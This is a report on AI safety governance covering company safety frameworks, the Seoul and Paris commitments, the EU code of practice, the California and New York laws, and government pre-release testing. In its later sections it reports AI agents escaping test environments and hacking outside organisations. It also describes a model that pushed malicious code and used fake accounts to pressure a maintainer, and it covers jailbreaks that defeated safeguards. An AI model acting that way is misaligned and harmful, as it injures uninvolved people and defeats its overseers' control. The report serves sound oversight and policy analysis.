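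Holden Karnofsky (2026), who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast".

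OpenAI had already added a similar exception when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, arguing that such a release would raise the danger to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than a simple right to match competitors, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

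In its first framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause development or deployment, or take other protective steps, if a model reached a danger level before the safeguards were ready. In the February 2025 version, the company said its use of the framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar measures, since one company's safeguards do little for society if others have none. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier promise to pause.

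Some revisions broadened the frameworks. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list of risks and expanded its coverage of models that resist human control. But OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks that April.

Critics think the conditions about competitors defeat the purpose of the frameworks. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If each company may relax when another does, the least careful developer can set the standard for all of them, which Anthropic says it wants to avoid.

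The dispute is over whether a company that pauses alone would influence anyone else. If rivals or governments would follow, a company that drops its promise to pause gives up a useful way to influence them. If rivals would overtake it instead, a careful company that keeps the promise might lose its position without making anyone safer. There is no direct evidence either way, because none of the three companies has yet stopped work under such a promise while its rivals carried on. But a promise to pause matters most when competitors are behaving badly, and all three companies have now given themselves the option not to pause in that situation.

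Whether any of this broke the Seoul commitments depends on how their sentence letting approaches evolve is interpreted. Anthropic has a reasonable defence, since it published its reasons at length. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with revisions at xAI and Google DeepMind, which they found weakened the wording without a clear justification. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to let outside teams test its safeguards, but by August it said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. It had also removed specific thresholds that were in the draft, a month after releasing Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on cyber tests.

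### The late Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

Google faced a more basic complaint in 2025, about when a company has to publish its safety test results. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March without a model card. In early April, Gemini's head of product, Tulsee Doshi, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that Google had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April, which critics said lacked detail, and a fuller one at the end of the month.

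In August, *Time* reported that 60 British parliamentarians had signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that UK AISI and other outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5.

Google's answer addresses whether anyone tested the model, but the complaint was mainly about what the public could see and when. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to report a model's capabilities and limits publicly and to explain how outsiders take part in assessing it, but the text sets no deadline for either. Google could therefore argue that publishing the model card late still met the commitments. Calling the release "experimental" is a weaker defence, because the public could already use the model and the label did not change what harm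 it could do.

A delay matters most when the tests have found a possible risk. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) records that one of Google's models reached an alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks, so the company tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards. Customers and other developers would want to know about a result like that before the model is in wide use.

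### The Paris Call

France tried to build on Seoul with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia.

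The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but adds a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four people from civil society organisations. One of them is Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, who co-wrote the study that graded the frameworks. The list was still open and changing, according to the Canadian page.

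The United States and China are on neither list. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI are also missing, although all four signed in Seoul. Only five of the original 16 Seoul companies signed again in Paris: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

Developers agreed to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows little outside testing today could therefore keep this promise without changing anything. All the signers also committed to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", but as part of complying with standards that national authorities set or recognise, so the strength of that promise depends on the country.

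| | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Framework due by the February 2025 summit | None |
| Risk limits | Each company sets thresholds and explains them | None, but signers will work on a common framework for evaluation |
| Stopping | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds | Companies will have ways to shut down models they control, including during training |
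| Outside testing | External red-teaming, with independent evaluations considered "as appropriate" | Support for independent evaluators, with the qualifications above |
| Publication | The framework and how the company carries it out | Non-sensitive test findings in a standard format, with a shared public repository |
| Warnings | Companies will "work toward information sharing" | Companies and governments will share information on serious incidents and set up early warning systems |

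The Paris text is more specific than the Seoul text about publishing comparable results and being able to switch a model off. Governments also agreed to offer whistleblowers confidential channels, which the Seoul text does not mention. But Paris is much less exact than Seoul about when to switch a model off, and a shutdown mechanism is of limited use unless someone has decided that. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that the declaration lacks teeth. Mistral, which still had no safety framework 17 months after the Seoul deadline, could sign in Paris without agreeing to a new date for one.

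## The EU code of practice and the American state laws that made safety frameworks a duty

Mistral had by then signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which came out in July 2025 and sets firmer dates than the Paris Call. The code requires signers to have a safety framework at least two weeks before they put a model of the most powerful class on the market. California and New York followed with laws that require the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and a developer that breaks its framework can now be fined.

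### A voluntary way to meet a binding duty

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are frontier models that could do serious harm across society, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations qualifies. Article 55 requires developers to test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, but it gives very little detail on how to do so.

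Independent experts drafted the code's three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved it another way. However, under the safety chapter's terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Companies that do not sign have the same duties but must work out their own way of meeting them.

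### From risk identification to the AI Office

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides its safety chapter into ten commitments. A company first writes its safety framework and sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The company reviews the framework at least once a year and must list in the review any failures to follow it.

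The company must then identify the risks of its model, including four that are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful people. It must also look for other risks, from major accidents to threats to democracy, and write scenarios of how each risk could come about. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework three months before the code came out, but by signing the code it agreed to assess harmful manipulation, which is a very similar risk.

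The company next analyzes the risk by gathering evidence from outside the model, such as research papers and past incidents, and by testing the model, partly with open-ended exercises meant to reveal unexpected behavior. It works out the steps by which harm could occur and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate". The testing methods must be at least "state of the art", which the code defines as going beyond what developers already accept as best practice, so the standard should rise as the field improves.

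The company must then decide whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it sets measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier above the level the model has reached. It adds a safety margin because tests can underestimate a model and safeguards can fail. It may go ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable. This is close to the Seoul promise, and each company still chooses its own tiers, but the requirement that tiers be measurable is new. The code also has no exception for a company whose rivals are less careful.

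If the risks are too great, the company adds safeguards and assesses the model again. Its security must also hold against at least a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also consider insiders, including spies who got themselves hired. Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from its own security standard two months before the code appeared. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one anybody can already download.

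The company puts all this in a Model Report, which the AI Office should receive by the time the model goes on the market. In it, the company explains why it thinks the risks are acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report includes all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test, so that officials don't see only examples the company picked. A company that used no independent outside testers has to justify that. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends an interim version without delay. For its most capable models, the company generally updates the report every six months.

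The AI Office does not have to approve the report before the model is released. It receives the evidence at about the time of release, so any objection will usually come after the public has the model.

The public may see much less than the AI Office, because companies publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. This could explain why the Future of Life Institute could not find a framework from Mistral in July 2026, even though Mistral had signed the code. Mistral may have sent the AI Office one that outsiders have not seen.

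The chapter also covers how companies divide responsibility for risk. For example, the executive responsible for monitoring risk must not also run research or product development. More than a year after the code came out, companies still needed help with this part. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis with a detailed checklist, focuses on the division of responsibilities because that is where "the need for clarification is greatest".

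### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission lists 28 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms with no frontier model, so the safety chapter has no practical effect on them. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions an overreach. It therefore has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

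Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The objection is serious because a voluntary text can add duties that no parliament voted for if regulators treat it as the normal way to comply. Meta is still bound by Article 55, however, and without a text that both sides have accepted in advance, it has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are also missing from the list of signatories.

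### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the law appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

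The amendments delayed duties for many "high-risk" AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI in products such as machinery to August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models still began on 2 August 2026. The amendments also gave the AI Office clearer powers of inspection and sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

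The AI Office can demand information, test a model itself and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). But the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the preferred first step, to be followed by formal powers if talking is not enough.

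The AI Office used the mildest of those powers within a month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. The headline of Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) puts the number of companies asked for information in the dozens. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

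The hardest questions went to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations that summer. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists the subjects of the request: the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

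By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal case against either company. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. But Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings in December or January.

A case would test the Act's scope, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Lawyers told Euronews that the Act therefore does not cover the incidents, while Bloomberg's sources said they could still count as a failure to assess risk. The code is clearer on this point. Its signers, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, accept that they should assess risks throughout development, even before a model goes on the market. But the code only helps companies show that they comply with the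 Act, so if the Act does not cover internal testing, there may be no penalty for breaking that part of the code.

A slow start need not prevent the Commission from fining a company. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which the five-year time limit for a fine would restart with each of six investigative steps, up to a maximum of ten years. A bigger weakness is that officials rely mostly on what companies tell them. An open letter from The Future Society and other campaign groups, summarised by Uuk, argued that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and urged the EU to build the capacity to check claims about test results and computing power.

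### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, followed a stricter AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom convened a group of experts, who recommended an approach of "trust, but verify". State senator Scott Wiener used their report to expand SB 53, which had been a smaller bill. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he called the expanded version a first-in-the-nation transparency requirement. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

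SB 53's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's figure. Each must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework has to explain how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside testers, protects model weights, governs its decisions and responds to incidents. Companies that wrote frameworks for the Seoul summit had already written about most of these subjects. The law does not set the thresholds or require outside testing, so a company must describe its approach to each subject but can choose a weak one.

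The list does go beyond common practice in one respect, by covering the danger from models that a company uses only internally, including the chance that a model gets around human oversight. Companies must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of this risk.

SB 53 also sets a deadline for publication, which the Seoul commitments did not. Developers must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they deploy it, and the largest developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside testers in that report. Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have broken this rule, though Google might have argued that the "experimental" release was exempt, because the law does not count a release made mainly to develop or evaluate a model.

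The largest change is that a company's own promises become enforceable. If a large developer fails to follow its framework, or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance, the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

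A company may not punish an employee for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the most serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who found the same evidence would have to rely on older, general laws. Winshell traced the narrow definition to late amendments (*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, 2025).

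New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. While the bill awaited the governor's signature, California enacted its own law. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) argues that California's law had given up safety and liability provisions under industry lobbying. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble California's law, and the rewrite removed the ban.

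| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Framework | Goes to the AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | Published | Published |
| Standard | Measurable tiers, methods at least "state of the art" | The company's own | The company's own |
| Enforcer | AI Office | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |
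| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

New York's new office could matter more than its larger fines, because it will have staff whose job is to read these documents. California relies on an attorney general with many other responsibilities.

### Alleged breaches in California

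The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "high" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model acting on its own against human wishes, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

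OpenAI may well have meant that. But it also benefits from the unclear sentence it wrote, because under SB 53 an attorney general has to prove what the framework meant before proving a breach.

The state has since pursued OpenAI over the hacking incident instead. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on the company on 29 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued in November, alleging that OpenAI had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). A claim of misleading the public could rest on SB 53 or on California's much older consumer protection law, which does not depend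 on what a company put in its framework.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Companies and the Trump administration have argued that fifty different sets of state rules would slow down American AI. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His executive order also put some states' broadband funding at risk. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override many state rules.

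An executive order cannot repeal a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examined how California should implement it. Ziosi had helped lead the drafting of the EU code. She and her colleagues expect California's choices to affect AI governance well outside the state.

California has kept legislating too. Newsom's deadline for signing the year's AI bills fell on 30 September 2026, a day after Trump and AI executives signed their accord. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) described a "growing tension at the heart of U.S. AI governance" in those days. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI. Any bill to override state laws will now need Democratic votes, and Democrats are likely to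 want substantial federal rules in return.

### Does the law fix a floor or reward vague promises?

Imagine two companies, Alder and Birch, both subject to SB 53. In its framework, Alder promises that an outside laboratory will test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, and that it will not release a model if people using it complete a fifth more tasks than people with only a web search. Birch promises in its framework to "assess severe risks using appropriate methods and apply safeguards where warranted".

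Alder and Birch are each about to release a new model. Alder's laboratory is running two weeks late, so the company has its own specialists carry out the full test. They find that users complete a tenth more tasks, and Alder releases the model. Birch has two employees question its model for an afternoon, decides that this much testing was appropriate, and releases it too.

Alder has broken its framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Birch has probably broken nothing, though it knows far less about its model. Alder's lawyers will suggest changing "will" to "may" in the next version, which the law allows as long as Alder publishes the change and a reason. If Alder agrees, both companies will comply with the law, but Alder will no longer be committed to the outside test.

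Supporters of the law can reply that Birch might have had no framework without it, since several Seoul signers still had none long after their deadline. A law also covers companies that refuse to sign anything, and it stops a signer from quietly dropping a promise when a new administration or competitor arrives. Because Birch's vague sentence is now public, customers, journalists and legislators can compare it with Alder's.

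California's fine is unlikely to change companies' behavior much. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about $385 million a week. If a two-week delay cost it even 1% of its revenue for that period, it would lose more than seven times the maximum fine for one violation. At 3% of annual revenue, the EU's fine would be $600 million. In California, companies probably worry less about the fine than about the lawsuit, the internal documents it would reveal and the press coverage. Alder is the most exposed to these risks because its promises are clear enough for the public to see when it breaks them.

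There is little direct evidence that the laws have made companies promise less. xAI weakened its promise on outside testing before SB 53 became law, and Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause because of competition. However, Anthropic has separated its legal promises from its voluntary ones. In December 2025 it published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document that can go further. This lets a company make ambitious promises in the voluntary document without risking a fine, but the state cannot easily enforce them.

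The EU code deals better with Birch. Birch would have to define measurable tiers in its framework and explain in its Model Report why there was no outside test, and the AI Office could ask for random samples from that afternoon's questions. Birch could still choose a tier that no model will reach for years. To object, the AI Office would need staff who can tell that the tier is too high, which is harder than noticing a missing document.

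American legislators could also raise the minimum without waiting for new science. SaferAI's grades showed that a company could score far higher than any of its rivals by copying the best provisions already in use. A state could make some of those provisions compulsory, starting with measurable thresholds and a named person who can stop a release. Birch's sentence would then be illegal, and Alder would have less to gain from weakening its own.

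## Government testing of models before release

CAISI and UK AISI can examine a model directly, often before the public can use it, whereas an official who reads Birch's framework learns only what Birch chose to include. Both bodies depend on voluntary agreements for access. A developer can decline to hand over a model, and it does not have to delay a release because of a worrying test result.

### The agreements

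Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023, around the time of the first AI safety summit. In April 2024 the two governments agreed to develop tests together. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the US institute access to their major new models before and after release. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, in consultation with its British counterpart.

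A memorandum of understanding states what two parties intend to do and usually creates no legal duty, so it is easy to change. CAISI later renegotiated both agreements, MeriTalk reported. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the two partnerships "ongoing". On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, does not list the changes to the earlier agreements, so readers cannot tell whether the government gained or lost access. Meta and Amazon, which also develop large models, were not among the five.

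UK AISI also relies on leading developers voluntarily letting it test their models before release, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. In 2025 the British government signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that cover both security research and the use of AI in public services. AISI has also announced a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind.

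### How a test works

According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards, though each developer decides whether to do so. If a model refuses every question about nerve agents, testers can't tell how much it knows about them. Testers also need the version with its safeguards on, to see how hard they are to defeat.

CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified settings. This may be the most useful thing a government can offer, since the details of a real weapon are often secret and a company's own staff may not be allowed to see them. Government specialists can check whether a model's answer would work, but they may not be able to tell the company exactly what the model got right.

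The testers then choose what to measure. In their joint tests in 2024, the two institutes looked at biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of safeguards. In some tests they asked the model questions with known answers, and in others they had it work as an agent, for example by trying to break into a practice system.

CAISI has brought in outside help to build tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the testing company Scale AI developed with CAISI. The partnership began in February 2025, and the government chose chemistry as its first subject. Experts selected questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, and evaluators with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale keeps the questions private because models can learn the answers to widely distributed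 tests.

Scale ran about 30 frontier models on DualChem. On average they answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model reached about 67%. The models often identified that a question could have a dangerous use but answered it anyway. They did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although the researchers had expected them to.

This suggests that the models' refusals don't correspond very well to danger. But a correct answer to a chemistry question does not show that a novice could make anything with it. Scale also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells testing to governments and companies, and Meta, whose models a government might want to test, bought 49% of it in 2025.

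How long a test lasts depends mostly on the developer's release schedule. In their 2024 reports, the two institutes cautioned that they had limited time and resources and might have found more if they had tested for longer. A separate executive order of June 2026 offers the government up to 30 days with a model before release. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had objected to the longer period and praised the change because companies could now take part "without delaying new model releases".

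When the testing window is short, testers must choose between starting early, on a version the developer may never release, and waiting for the final version, which may leave the developer only days to fix whatever they find. An experiment comparing novices with and without access to the model can take several weeks by itself.

The developer and other parts of the US government learn the results. Evaluators from several agencies can take part in a test, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of experts that CAISI convenes to look at AI and national security. The public may learn the results much later or not at all.

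The developer then decides whether to fix a problem, delay the release, or accept the risk and go ahead. NIST describes the aim of the testing as "driving voluntary product improvements". According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, officials were not blocking releases under the May agreements, though their reviews could influence how and when a model came out.

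### The joint tests of 2024

The two institutes ran their first joint test in autumn 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They gave the company their findings before it released the model on 22 October, and they published a report four weeks later. Their second joint test was of OpenAI's o1. They published that report within two weeks of the model's release on 5 December.

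The reports compared each new model with the best of several earlier ones. These are some of the results for cybersecurity.

| Model | Test | New model | Best earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | US institute, 40 public challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | UK institute, apprentice-level tasks | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | US institute, 40 public challenges | 45% | 35% |

The US result put Claude slightly behind the best earlier model, while the British result put it ahead. Neither difference is large. On 40 challenges, the gap between 32.5% and 35% is a single challenge. The lead for o1 is four challenges, which is more convincing but still a small number on which to base a decision about national security. (The problem of comparing results from different testers is large enough to have its own exercises, which the two institutes have run with other countries.)

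The institutes' results on safeguards were clearer. The US team got past Claude's built-in protections in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks, and the British team also got past them routinely. Anthropic released the model anyway because it had judged the model to be below the level of danger at which its own framework called for stronger protection. Officials who disagreed could have told Anthropic, but they could not have prevented the release.

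These two reports gave the public more information than most company documents of the time. They described the kinds of task the testers used, how the model compared with others and where the testers were unsure.

### Fixes, and what repeated testing adds

By 2025 the two institutes were devoting more of their effort to finding specific weaknesses for developers to fix. That September, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of the work.

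CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. By combining them with a known weakness, an attacker could have taken control of what the agent had access to during a session. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

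Anthropic gave both institutes repeated access to its safety classifiers and patched several of the weaknesses they found. It restructured part of the system in response to one type of attack, because a patch would have stopped only the version the testers used.

These are the best documented cases in which a government test changed a product. The evidence comes mainly from the companies, which had good reason to present the partnership as a success, and it doesn't show how many reports they disagreed with or did not act on. Still, it seems unlikely that a law could have produced a fix in a day. The engineers trusted the testers enough to give them deep access, and the testers reported privately to people who could change the code.

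Testers who see models from several companies can also spot trends that a single developer would miss. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, UK AISI said it had found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many forbidden requests, in every system it had tested. But as safeguards improved, the expert work needed to find one was rising fast, and fewer people had the skill and patience to do it. For two models released six months apart, the time it took to find one for biological misuse went from about ten minutes to more than seven hours.

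Governments can test open-weight models without an agreement with the developer, because anyone can download them, but they usually have to wait until the developer releases them. In September 2025, CAISI published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common jailbreak, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the same test.

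In 2026 AISI compared open and closed models on cyber tasks. Two recent open models from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that testers find in a closed model today will appear in a freely downloadable model within about six months. The closed model's developer can add safeguards to its own product but has no control over the downloadable one. Hospitals, banks and software companies could use those months to repair their own systems if someone tells them what the testers found, which is a reason to share findings even when the developer has already fixed its model.

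CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. This number shows that testing had become routine. It is unclear how much of the testing took place before release, because NIST appears to count evaluations before and after release together. The number also doesn't show how many evaluations led to a change.

### When the test itself causes trouble

Government testers can also cause incidents. In July 2026, during UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, models took actions against real people uninvolved in the tests. In the most serious case, described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI found no real-world harm but called the incident serious.

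AISI published an incident report, then tightened the security and monitoring of its test environments. It also investigated why the model had not stayed within its limits, and Anthropic did its own analysis. AISI's openness about its own mistakes, which is rare among public bodies, is a reason to trust its other findings.

But the incident complicates the case for giving testers models with fewer safeguards. A realistic test of hacking needs a capable model, tools and something to attack. A more realistic test also lets the model do more damage if it gets out. When more than one institute tests each model, it could get out from more places, and each institute needs good security before it receives the model.

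### A small centre with a large job

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. CAISI has the smaller budget even though nearly all the companies under agreement with it are based in the United States.

The agency has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. He had resigned by 21 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. A developer that wants to raise a delicate problem with the government has had to deal with one director after another.

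Unless Congress writes the centre into law, an administration can rename it or give its work to someone else. In June the House science committee advanced a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte that would do this and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company may well prefer one competent tester to several agencies with different demands, so OpenAI's support doesn't necessarily mean that it expects the centre to be lenient.

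The June executive order complicated CAISI's position by letting the National Security Agency decide which models qualify for early review. Gizmodo, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. They expected CAISI to continue its tests, but it was unclear whether it could still publish the results.

By August, members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not published its voluntary testing framework, finalised in August. In October, the company Scale, rather than the centre, released the DualChem results from their work together.

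Some secrecy is reasonable here too, since developers might stop sharing unreleased models if they expected the press to report every flaw. But the 2024 reports showed that an institute can publish scores and general conclusions without revealing its methods. When it publishes nothing, a company can still say that the government tested its model, but outsiders cannot tell how thorough the test was or what the government concluded.

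Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings that are awkward for the industry. Others hope that the connection will bring the centre more influence and money. The critics' fear is harder to test because the centre no longer publishes its results, so readers cannot compare them with what UK AISI and the developers found.

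### Whether a test has ever stopped a release

Most of the documented changes fixed safeguards in products that companies were already selling and in some they were about to release.

The closest a government has come to stopping a release was in June 2026, when the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. The request cited security concerns, but it came from two White House offices, and the article does not link it to a particular CAISI result.

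This makes it hard to judge how much influence the testers have. One company might delay a release because of a private conversation with CAISI and never mention the reason. Another might schedule its launch so that testing ends before it can affect the release. The public could not tell these cases apart. It would help if developers had to state in the model card which government bodies tested the model, for how long and with what access, and what the developer changed as a result. Developers could disclose all of this without revealing how to break the safeguards.

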